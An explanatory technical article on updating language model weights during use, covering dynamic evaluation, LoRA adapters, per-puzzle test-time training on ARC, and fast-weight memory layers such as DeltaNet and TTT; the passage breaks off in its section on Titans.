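# Changing a language model's weights while it is in use: test-time training, self-edits and learned memory modules

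## What it means to change a model's weights during use

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, called parameters or weights, which determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights during training and usually keep them fixed, or "frozen", during use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence: train the model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. Users receive improvements as new versions, which the developer trains separately and can test before release.

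Test-time training departs from this sequence by updating some of a model's parameters during use, through gradient steps on new data such as a puzzle, a long document or a user's corrections. The aim is for the model to keep learning after its initial training. A frozen coding assistant that finished training in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake in the same codebase however often its user corrects it.

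### Loss, gradient steps and adapters

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69 nats; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 50 does about as well as an even guess among 50 tokens.

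A gradient step lowers the loss slightly. The gradient records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and the step moves each weight a small distance the other way. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write it as follows for a model that updates itself after every token:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Wₜ₋₁ stands for the weights before the update, ℓₜ for the loss on token t, ∇ℓₜ for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Ordinary training applies the same rule to a huge prepared collection of text. The formula has no term to protect other skills stored in the weights that this text does not exercise, unless somebody adds one.

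Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation and memory, so many methods train an adapter instead, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further gradient training of a finished model on a chosen dataset. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx for an input x. If W₀ is 12,288 by 12,288, it holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins, and subtracting BA restores the original matrix exactly. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

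Because an adapter is separate from the model's original weights, it is easy to keep one per task or per user and to delete any of them. While an adapter is switched on, it can still change the model's behaviour, because the output depends on the sum of the original weights and the adapter's.

### Learning in context and learning in weights

A model can also learn with its weights fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt contains several solved examples, a large model will often solve the next one in the same way. The examples affect the model only while they stay in the context window, the text it can process at once. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that memory features in chat products also work this way, with software looking up a stored note or document and placing it in the context. Deleting the note removes its influence, but nobody has a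 comparably reliable way to remove a single lesson from the weights, other than returning to an earlier copy.

The two routes also differ in how flexibly a model can use what it has learned. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Some of these facts named a fictional celebrity and then described her, for instance as the director of a certain film. When later given the description, the model preferred the right name nearly every time if the facts were in the prompt, but almost never if it had learned them through fine-tuning. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger body of related knowledge, and it nearly disappeared when the fine-tuning data also included rephrasings and inferences that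 a model had written from the facts.

Researchers update weights during use partly because context is limited and takes a lot of compute, and partly because weights seem to suit a different kind of information. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) took one gradient step after every 128 tokens of a book. On models with standard attention (the mechanism that lets a model look back at earlier tokens), this lowered the next-token loss by 5–8%. With these updates, a small model with a window of about 2,000 tokens predicted the books better than its frozen copy did with 32,000 tokens of context. But on question-answering tests, the updates recovered none of the accuracy lost when the relevant text fell outside the model's window. Saka concludes that the weights had absorbed style and vocabulary, but no facts that the model could retrieve to answer a question. The exact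 percentages are tentative, because this is a single-author preprint that tested between 10 and 100 documents per model.

Weights seem able to store something specific if the loss targets the model's behaviour instead of the wording. When Saka wrote facts into the weights with the next-token loss, the model recalled 30% of them in conversation, against 80% with the facts in context, and its score on a school mathematics test fell by 36 to 38 points. A second procedure trained the weights to reproduce the judgements the model made while a stated rule was in its prompt. This procedure came within a point of the in-context accuracy on two models and left the mathematics score intact.

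### Origins

Updating a language model on the text it is predicting is called dynamic evaluation. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017) trace it to Mikolov and colleagues (2010), who took a gradient step at every position. Their version cuts the text into short segments, five words long in the word-level experiments. The model predicts a segment, then takes one gradient step on the loss before moving to the next. Because it predicts each segment before updating on it, the model never trains on a word it has yet to predict. They also added a term that pulls the weights a fraction of the way back towards their trained values at each step, so old adaptations fade. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, dynamic evaluation lowered perplexity from 66.1 to 44.3.

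The same group applied the method to Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019). In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) tested it on 100 books in sequence. The frozen model had an average loss of 2.26 nats per token. Updating the weights continuously across all the books lowered the loss to 2.23, and updating them within each book but restoring the original weights before the next lowered it to 2.20. A model that had specialised in the previous books often did worse than the frozen one at the start of the next. Discarding updated weights after an answer, a document or a session is called a reset, while an update kept for later inputs is called persistent.

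The name "test-time training" comes from computer vision. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for adapting an image classifier to pictures unlike those in its training set, such as blurred or noisy ones. A new picture has no label, so there is no classification loss to train on. The method therefore adds a second task, in which it rotates the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. The two tasks share the network's lower layers. For each new picture, the standard version takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, classifies the picture with the updated layers, and then resets them. An online version takes one step per picture and keeps the updated weights.

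On seven classes of video frames, accuracy rose from 42.4% for a frozen network trained on both tasks to 45.2% with resets and 45.4% online. Accuracy on ships rose by eleven points, but accuracy on airplanes did not improve. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to rotation being a less meaningful task for airplanes. Consistent with this, their theoretical analysis shows that, in a simplified setting, a step on one loss helps with the other task when the gradients of the two losses are correlated.

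Sun and colleagues had trained their network on the rotation task beforehand. Dynamic evaluation normally skips this preparation. The developer trains the model to predict well with fixed weights, then changes those weights during use. Tandon and colleagues describe the remedy with two loops. The inner loop is the learning done during use, which consists of gradient steps on the incoming text. The outer loop is the earlier training that prepares the model to learn well during use. It runs the inner loop on many practice texts, measures the loss of the updated weights, and adjusts the starting weights W₀ to make that loss small. This requires gradients of gradients, since each practice run contains gradient steps. In a toy network without attention, updating the weights without this preparation barely improved on leaving them fixed, while the prepared version came close to a Transformer with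 full attention.

### Two meanings of one name

"Test-time training" now has two meanings, which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes in a footnote. The paper studies the temporary fine-tuning of a finished model and reports its best results on the visual puzzles of the ARC benchmark. The method starts from trained weights θ₀, builds a small dataset from the test input, minimises a loss on that dataset, and uses the resulting weights to answer.

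The other meaning concerns recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text, called the hidden state, from one token to the next. The hidden state is ordinarily a set of activations, but some designers treat it as the weights of a small model inside the layer and treat the rule that updates it as a gradient step on a recall task. The layer then learns on every input as part of its normal operation. Parameters that a model changes while it processes input are called fast weights, as opposed to the slow weights set in training.

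The two can have some of the same effects. Saka also tried gradient steps on hybrid models, in which three of every four blocks keep this kind of fast-weight state, and the gain shrank to under 1%. Saka attributes this to those blocks already doing the adapting that the gradient step would add. That is plausible, though the hybrid and standard models come from different releases and may differ in other ways.

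### Safety training and the harmful-compliance rate

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer gives it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety training produces safety dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing to write malware while still helping to fix a broken program. These are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so changing those weights during use could in principle disturb them.

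The usual measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Papers call it the attack success rate, even in experiments without an attacker. The rate depends heavily on the evaluator. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same 520 answers from one model and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 5.0%. Some evaluators count any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance. Stricter criteria, like those of the test suite *HarmBench* (2024), require a clear instance of the harmful behaviour and exclude answers that only discuss it.

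Results also depend on how harmful answers are counted. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends stating whether a percentage refers to single answers or to requests with at least one success among several attempts. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, about 40% of requests would produce at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. The safest comparison is between the same model before and after an update, using the same requests and the same judge. Even then, small differences mean little. *SafeStart* (2026), which tests whether models still refuse when operators run fewer of their internal components, found that rerunning unchanged models on its 472 requests could shift the rate by up to 2.75 percentage points.

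A low rate of harmful compliance can also come from a useless model, since a model that refuses every request scores zero. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), three training mixtures for GPT-3.5 reduced harmful compliance from 1.7% to 0.39%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 4.3%.

### Four questions for any method

To describe a method that changes weights during use, it is enough to say which parameters change, what loss drives the change, who chooses the data, and how long the change lasts.

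For example, the simplest version of a coding assistant for one company's repository reads a file of team conventions at the start of each session. Reading the file changes no parameters, so the other three questions do not apply.

Now suppose that the assistant trains an adapter on the repository when a programmer opens it. Training changes the adapter to reduce the next-token loss on the company's code and leaves the original weights fixed. Judging by Saka's results, the assistant would probably learn naming habits and layout more readily than the exact arguments of a rarely used function. The data comes from everyone who has written a file in the repository, including strangers whose libraries the company has copied into it. If the software deletes the adapter when the session closes, a bad update lasts only for that session.

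The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a different assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The loss favors whatever users approve of, and users supply the data without necessarily knowing it. The weights are never reset, so after six months they differ from those the evaluators tested. An operator could confine the changes to one adapter per customer, which would keep each team's habits within that team. If all customers share the same weights, corrections made at one company change the code CodeBot suggests at another.

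## Fine-tuning on a single puzzle before answering it

CodeBot's weights would drift for months, but a system can instead train on one problem for a few minutes, answer it and then reset its weights. Akyürek and colleagues developed such a procedure for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC in 2019 to test how well a machine learns a new rule from very few examples.

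An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, typically three, followed by one or more inputs without outputs. A single unstated rule turns every input into its output, and the solver must work out that rule and draw the missing grids. The rule might be to drop shapes to the bottom edge, for example, or to complete a symmetrical pattern. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle has its own logic, so nobody can prepare for it, and that the rules require only ideas small children already have, such as objects and simple counting. A solver gets two attempts at each missing output, and one wrong cell makes an attempt fail.

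The original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, includes 400 public puzzles for training and 400 for evaluation. People solve about 60% of the evaluation puzzles on average. A harder collection in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

### One puzzle, step by step

Akyürek and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 models and gave them each grid as rows of digits. They first fine-tuned the whole model on synthetic puzzles. Some came from RE-ARC, a library that produces new examples for the 400 training puzzles, and others from 6,426 small puzzle-making programs written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They did this fine-tuning once, then carried out all later steps separately for each test puzzle.

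A puzzle might have three example pairs, A, B and C, in which shapes fall to the bottom edge. The answer to the test input is unknown, so the procedure builds practice puzzles from the example pairs, whose outputs are known. It hides the output of C, and the model has to predict it from A, B and the input of C. Hiding the output of A or B instead gives two more practice puzzles. The two visible examples in each can appear in either order, for six practice puzzles in total.

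The software then applies the same transformation to every grid in a practice puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues list 20 transformations, including rotations, mirror images, shifts and enlargements. A quarter turn makes the shapes move sideways instead of down, but it does so in every pair, so the practice puzzle still has one consistent rule. Each of the six practice puzzles now has 21 versions, including the original, which makes 126 training items. Swapping colours throughout a puzzle could supply many more, since ten colours can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways. Akyürek and colleagues capped the dataset at 250 items per puzzle. A puzzle with four examples would exceed the cap even without colour swaps, because 4 × 6 × 21 is 504.

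Training makes two passes over these items in batches of two, which comes to 126 gradient steps for the three-example puzzle. The loss covers the hidden output and the outputs of all the visible examples except the first, because no one could infer the rule before seeing an example. The steps change only a rank-128 LoRA adapter specific to this puzzle.

The updated model then answers several versions of the real puzzle, some rotated and some mirrored, with two orderings of the examples for each. The software turns every predicted grid back to its original orientation and votes in two stages. It keeps the three most frequent predictions within each transformation, then pools them and submits the two most frequent overall. The next puzzle starts from the same fine-tuned model with a new adapter. On one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, 100 puzzles took about 12 hours, or about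 seven minutes each.

In this design, people fix the transformations and settings beforehand. SEAL, a later method in which a model writes its own training data, lets the model choose them.

### What the procedure achieved in 2024

Akyürek and colleagues tested their design choices on 80 of the 400 evaluation puzzles with a one-billion-parameter model. They report accuracy rising from 5% to 29%. The 29 looks like a number of puzzles, since they also say that removing components reduced the number solved by 16, 11 or 7 and express these losses as shares of 29. If so, the accuracy was about 36% (29 of 80). On either reading, the updated model solved roughly six times as many puzzles as the same model with the examples only in its prompt.

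A parallel set of tests used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, mostly in text, such as closing brackets in the right order or choosing a film similar to several others. In these tests, the model had eight billion parameters and was given ten solved examples per task.

| Version of the procedure | ARC puzzles solved, of 80 | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 29 | 57.8% |
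| No weight updates, examples in the prompt | about a sixth as many | 50.5% |
| Training on single pairs instead of leave-one-out puzzles | 18 | 51.5% |
| No transformations | 13 | not used |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 | higher than 57.8% |
| Loss on the hidden output only | 26 | 54.4% |
| One ordering of the examples | not tested | 55.7% |

The form of the training data matters a great deal. Training on the same examples as single input-output pairs gained only one point on BIG-Bench Hard over leaving the weights unchanged. Leave-one-out items give the model practice at what it must do at test time, which is to infer the next output from several examples.

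Sharing one adapter across tasks worsened performance on ARC and improved it on BIG-Bench Hard. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that ARC puzzles have such similar formats that a shared adapter receives conflicting gradients, whereas the BIG-Bench Hard tasks have distinct instructions and some teach skills that others need. For instance, training on ordering five objects helps with ordering three.

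Accuracy rose by at least two percentage points on 12 of the 27 text tasks and fell by at least that much on two. Bracket matching and spotting humorous changes to names improved most. Accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, perhaps because the task requires working through steps in sequence, which the model does not practise in this kind of training.

The procedure raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score on all 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. Applied to BARC, a stronger model from another team, it scored 53.0%, compared with 39.3% for BARC's own test-time training. Both versions updated weights, so the 14-point difference comes from how Akyürek and colleagues trained and voted. Adding a program-synthesis system, which writes short programs and checks them against the examples, raised the score to 61.9%, close to the human average of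 60.2%.

These figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The team tuned its settings on 80 of the 400 puzzles, and all 400 were public, so some may have been in Llama 3's training data. The ensemble scored 47.5% on puzzles that the organisers had not published.

### The competition systems and the Tiny Recursive Model

Per-puzzle training soon became standard in the ARC Prize, an annual competition on the data-science platform Kaggle that limits how much computing an entry may use. In 2025, 1,455 teams competed on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% at about $0.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top scores in 2024 and 2025.

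NVARC's entry combined test-time training with other methods. ARC Prize (2025) describes it as an ensemble that used large amounts of synthetic data, an improved version of the test-time-trained model with which a team called the ARChitects had won in 2024, and components from the Tiny Recursive Model. The ARChitects came second this time, with 16.53%, after switching to a model that fills in a grid, refines it over repeated passes, and scores candidate answers from several perspectives. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, using test-time fine-tuning, ensembles of transformed puzzles and new pretraining techniques.

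The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the competition's best-paper prize. It has seven million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the larger Llama model. The network holds a draft answer and internal notes. It revises the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. The model solves about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

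That cycle changes the network's activations but not its weights. However, the published training run mixes the example pairs of the test puzzles with those of the training puzzles. The model therefore trains on examples from all the test puzzles before answering any of them, and its weights are not reset between puzzles.

Some systems use no earlier training. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains 76,000 parameters on that puzzle's examples alone. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card and solves at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small Transformer from scratch at test time on the examples from both the training and evaluation puzzles, which took an hour and a half. The 44% score is self-reported.

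### How much comes from the weight updates

The ARC scores depend on at least three things: weight updates on the test puzzle, synthetic data in earlier training, and voting over transformed versions of the puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues report a rise from 18.3% to 47.1%. Both figures come from a model that had already trained on synthetic puzzles, so synthetic data cannot directly explain the difference. The higher figure includes voting, but it is unclear from the paper's description whether the lower one does too.

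The BIG-Bench Hard experiment isolates the effect of the update better because it used no synthetic fine-tuning, transformations or voting. Given the same ten examples, the model was 7.3 points more accurate with an update than without one. The standard errors over five random choices of examples averaged 0.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It's much smaller than the sixfold gain on ARC, which suggests that the large ARC numbers depend on conditions particular to those puzzles. One is that Llama could solve almost none of them from a prompt alone. Another is that rotating an ARC puzzle produces another valid puzzle, and sentences have no equivalent transformation.

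*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) shows how much voting improves accuracy. Its system, VARC, treats a puzzle as an image-editing task for a network with 18 million parameters. The network takes one input grid at a time, along with a learned label for the puzzle. It is never given the examples alongside the test input, so they can affect its answer only through training. After about 70 seconds of training on a puzzle, a single prediction was right 35.9% of the time. A majority vote over 510 differently placed and transformed views raised this to 49.8%, and allowing a second attempt raised it to 54.5%. Voting and the second attempt together supplied about a third of the final score, with almost no extra computation.

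A controlled study from October 2026, *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, gives evidence on the other two ingredients. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) retrained VARC and the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC's own training examples, without the synthetic RE-ARC data. They adapted each model to one evaluation puzzle at a time and reset it after each. They varied how many example presentations each model received, both in pretraining and on the test puzzle.

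A version of VARC trained without the synthetic data scored 34.9%, against the published 54.5%, with the same budget on the test puzzle and a similar number of presentations in pretraining. The missing data is the most likely reason for most of that 20-point difference. The difference isn't an exact measure of the data's effect, because this version's pretraining also used more transformed copies of each puzzle, and each setting was run only once.

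More training on the test puzzle helped in every comparison. Raising the number of presentations per puzzle about twentyfold, from roughly 15,300 to 300,300, added a median of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for the Tiny Recursive Model. It also increased VARC's time per puzzle from under two minutes to nearly half an hour on an A100. Adding more transformed variants without more presentations was less reliable. In the worst case, an unpretrained VARC with the smaller number of presentations fell from 26.1% to 16.1% when the number of variants went from 51 to 1,001, presumably because each variant was presented too few times for the model to learn from it.

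The two models also differ in how much they depend on pretraining. Without it, VARC scored 35.5% at the largest budget, close to its best pretrained score of 40.0%. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 19.6% without pretraining and 37.5% with it. The VARC result is good evidence that gradient steps on a few examples can teach an untrained network a rule, though Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck used voting throughout, so the score is not due to the updates alone.

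Training on each puzzle separately also improves scores. When Hu, Cy and colleagues trained one copy of VARC on all the test puzzles jointly, it scored about ten points lower than with separate training for each puzzle. They had expected the opposite, since joint training gives the model more data. They guess that the longer training made the network forget what it had learned beforehand. Akyürek and colleagues also saw a drop when they used a shared adapter. These results give developers a reason unrelated to safety to reset the model after every puzzle.

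### ARC after general models passed 90%

General-purpose models have since become far more accurate than these systems. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation's *GPT-5.6 Series* reported 92.5% for an OpenAI model.

Chollet and colleagues attribute the progress of commercial models up to late 2025 to the length of the reasoning they write before answering, which lets a model try an idea, check it and revise it. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version used 138,000. This revision happens in text, and their explanation doesn't involve weight updates during use. Outsiders can't entirely rule out such updates, because the developers don't publish everything about how they run their models,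 but longer reasoning seems enough to explain the scores.

ARC-AGI-2 may also have become a weaker test of whether models can solve unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour names, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently trained on a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize suspects that this helps current models but cannot tell by how much. The same doubt applies to the specialised systems, which train on thousands of synthetic puzzles that resemble the real ones.

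The 2026 competition will be the last to use ARC-AGI-2. Teams have until 2 November to submit, and ARC Prize will announce the results on 4 December. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report scoring 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard by combining NVARC's 2025 system with a solver that uses no neural network. The leaderboard uses different puzzles from the final ranking, so their score isn't directly comparable with NVARC's 24.03%. Their solver alone scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

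Small specialised models have also improved by other routes. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) claims that score for a Transformer with 75 million parameters that trained from scratch and produced its answers in a little over four hours on one processor. The company attributes the result to encoding the grids in two dimensions, transforming the training examples, predicting several tokens at once and reranking candidate answers. It also places an example directly in the model's context.

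On ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, a player has to discover the rules and goals of small video games by playing them. The leading entries rely on context rather than weight updates, even though a game supplies a steady stream of new experience to train on. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prizes to three systems that run open models of about 30 billion parameters. The first-place system writes and executes Python code as it plays and drops its oldest messages when the context fills up. The other two keep written notes on their observations. ARC Prize does not mention weight updates in its descriptions of the three systems.

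Commercial models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each move. OpenAI reported 38.3% from its own run, in which the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in a set-up that lets it carry forward notes it chose.

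In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues took their results as evidence that learning from a prompt has limits on unfamiliar tasks. That was a reasonable conclusion about the small models they tested, but it no longer holds for language models in general. The main reason to train on a single puzzle is now cost. It makes sense for someone with a small model, a handful of solved examples and no budget for long reasoning. If the task is in ordinary text, the seven-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard is a better guide to the likely improvement than any ARC result.

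## Layers and memory modules that learn as they read

Training an adapter for one ARC puzzle takes over a hundred gradient steps and several minutes. Recurrent layers with fast weights instead update a memory inside the layer as they read, taking a small gradient step every token or every few tokens.

Designers want such layers because processing long texts takes a lot of computation. Standard attention keeps an entry for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer does the same amount of work for every token because its state has a fixed size, but it must compress thousands of tokens into that state. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, reason that gradient descent is already good at compression, since training a language model compresses a huge collection of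 text into its weights.

### Storing pairs by correcting errors

For each token, a memory layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers) by multiplying the token's internal representation by three matrices of slow weights. The key is an address, the value is the content to store there, and the query is an address to look up. After the sentence "the gate code is 4471", a useful memory would hold a key for the gate code and a value for 4471. A later question about the gate should produce a query close to that key. The outer loop adjusts the three matrices so that what the layer stores and retrieves helps the model predict text.

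The simplest memory is a matrix W, which returns Wk when the layer reads it with key k. To store a value v under that key, the layer reduces the squared error between what the memory returns and what it should return:

ℓ(W) = ‖Wk − v‖²

The gradient of this loss with respect to W is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ, a matrix with one row for each entry of the value and one column for each entry of the key. A gradient step with step size η therefore gives

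W_new = W + 2η (v − Wk) kᵀ

This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. If the memory already returns v, the bracket is zero and the update changes nothing. With a step size of 0.5, the factor 2η is 1. If the key also has length one, reading the memory with k after the update gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v.

The same step also changes the memory's output for another key k′ by the error (v − Wk) multiplied by the dot product of k and k′, which measures how much the two keys overlap. The dot product is zero for perpendicular keys and one for identical keys of length one.

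Take a memory that starts with zeros everywhere and stores two pairs, with a step size of 0.5.

- Pair A has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 1). The empty memory returns (0, 0), so the error is (2, 1). After the update, W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and A's key returns (2, 1).
- Pair B has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 1). The memory now returns (1.2, 0.6) for this key, so the error is (−1.2, 0.4). After the update, W has the rows (1.28, −0.96) and (1.24, 0.32).

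B's key now returns (0, 1) exactly, but A's key returns (1.28, 1.24) instead of (2, 1). The two keys have a dot product of 0.6, so storing B moved A's answer by 0.6 times B's error.

The memory could have stored both pairs, since a matrix with the rows (2, −1.5) and (1, 0.5) returns the right value for each key. Alternating between A and B for more steps would approach that matrix. But a layer that reads a text once takes only one step per pair, so newer pairs damage older ones wherever their keys overlap.

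### Linear attention and DeltaNet

Linear attention is a simplified form of attention. Standard attention scores each stored key by its dot product with the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to one with a function called softmax, and returns the weighted average of the values. Without the softmax, the output is the sum of every value multiplied by its key's dot product with the query. The layer can then add up the products of values and keys in advance and keep only one matrix:

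Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

This is the delta rule without the term for the current memory. Sun and colleagues prove that a linear memory gives the same outputs as linear attention if it starts at zero, uses a step size of 0.5 and computes every gradient at its starting weights. At those weights the memory returns zero for any key, so the error is always the whole value, and the layer adds that value regardless of what the updated memory already returns for the key.

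DeltaNet computes the error with the current weights instead. For the worked example, the two rules give these answers:

| | Returned for A's key | Returned for B's key |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Linear attention | (2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Delta rule | (1.28, 1.24) | (0, 1) |

Linear attention gets both pairs wrong, and it would give the same answers if B had come first. The delta rule has a smaller total error and favours the newest pair. If B's key had been (0, 1), which is perpendicular to A's, both rules would have stored both pairs perfectly.

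Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) introduced DeltaNet in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. They point out that at most d keys with d entries can be mutually perpendicular, so a matrix memory makes retrieval errors once it holds more than d associations. Adding pairs without removing any makes this worse. Their version of the delta rule computes a write strength β between zero and one from each token. If keys are normalised, the memory then returns, for that token's key, a mixture of the new value, weighted by β, and its previous output, weighted by 1 − β.

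The "secretly" in their title refers to work from thirty years earlier. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe how researchers in the 1980s experimented with connections that combined a slow weight and a fast one. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a slow network to produce the weight changes of a fast network, using sums of products of two vectors. Linear attention is the same computation apart from a normalising step. Irie and Gershman also explain that the softmax lets attention pick out one matching entry among many, and that without it even an endlessly growing list of keys and values can do no more than one matrix of fixed size. Linear Transformers with the purely additive rule perform much worse than standard Transformers.

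Some later update rules multiply the old memory by a number slightly below one at each step, so that old entries fade. Gated DeltaNet combines this fading with the delta rule. The delta rule is hard to train quickly, because each update depends on the one before, while graphics processors work best on many tokens at once. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) addressed this problem for DeltaNet.

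### TTT layers

The memory can also be a neural network instead of a matrix. Sun and colleagues call a layer built this way a TTT layer, for test-time training. If f is the small model inside the layer and W its weights, the layer does the following for each token xₜ:

ℓ(W; xₜ) = ‖f(kₜ; W) − vₜ‖²

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

zₜ = f(qₜ; Wₜ)

For each token, a TTT layer measures the error for the token's key and value, takes a gradient step, and then reads the updated memory with the token's query to produce the output zₜ. This inner loop changes only W. The outer loop trains the three matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and so determines what the inner loop will learn from a text. Training thus shapes the layer's practice task to improve next-token prediction, whereas people chose the rotation task for the 2019 image classifier.

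Sun and colleagues tested a linear map (TTT-Linear) and a two-layer network (TTT-MLP). Taking a gradient step for every token would be slow, so they group tokens in batches of 16 and compute all the gradients in a batch using the weights left by the previous batch. With a plain linear memory, pairs A and B from the worked example would give linear attention's answers if they were in the same batch and the delta rule's if they were in separate batches.

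The size of these batches matters a great deal. In a model with 125 million parameters, the version equivalent to linear attention treats all 2,048 tokens of a text as one batch and has a perplexity of 15.23, compared with 11.09 for the complete TTT-Linear. Switching to batches of 16, which updates the weights more often, accounts for 1.70 points of the improvement, more than any other change. Most of the rest comes from the surrounding design, with 1.22 points from normalisation and a direct path around the memory, and 0.90 from placing the layers in an architecture borrowed from Mamba, a popular recurrent model.

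The main experiments compared TTT models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters with a Transformer and Mamba. With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the Transformer performed about equally for the same training computation. With 8,000 tokens, both kinds of TTT layer did better than Mamba. On books, Mamba stopped benefiting from more text after about 16,000 tokens, while the TTT models and the Transformer kept improving up to 32,000, the longest context tested.

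These comparisons count arithmetic operations, so they understate how long TTT-MLP takes to run. Its two-layer memory makes better use of long texts than the linear one, but moving its weights in and out of the processor's memory takes a lot of time. Sun and colleagues leave open whether complicated memories can be worth the extra time. TTT-Linear didn't have this problem. At 2,000 tokens, its training step took 0.27 seconds, compared with 0.30 for the Transformer.

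### Titans: surprise, momentum and forgetting

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, start from the same loss and add two mechanisms to the update. Their memory M is a network with one or more layers, and it changes as follows:

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

In these equations, θₜ is the step size. ηₜ, which was the step size above, now sets how much of the previous change carries over, and αₜ sets how much of the old memory to erase. The layer computes all three from the current token, using slow weights.

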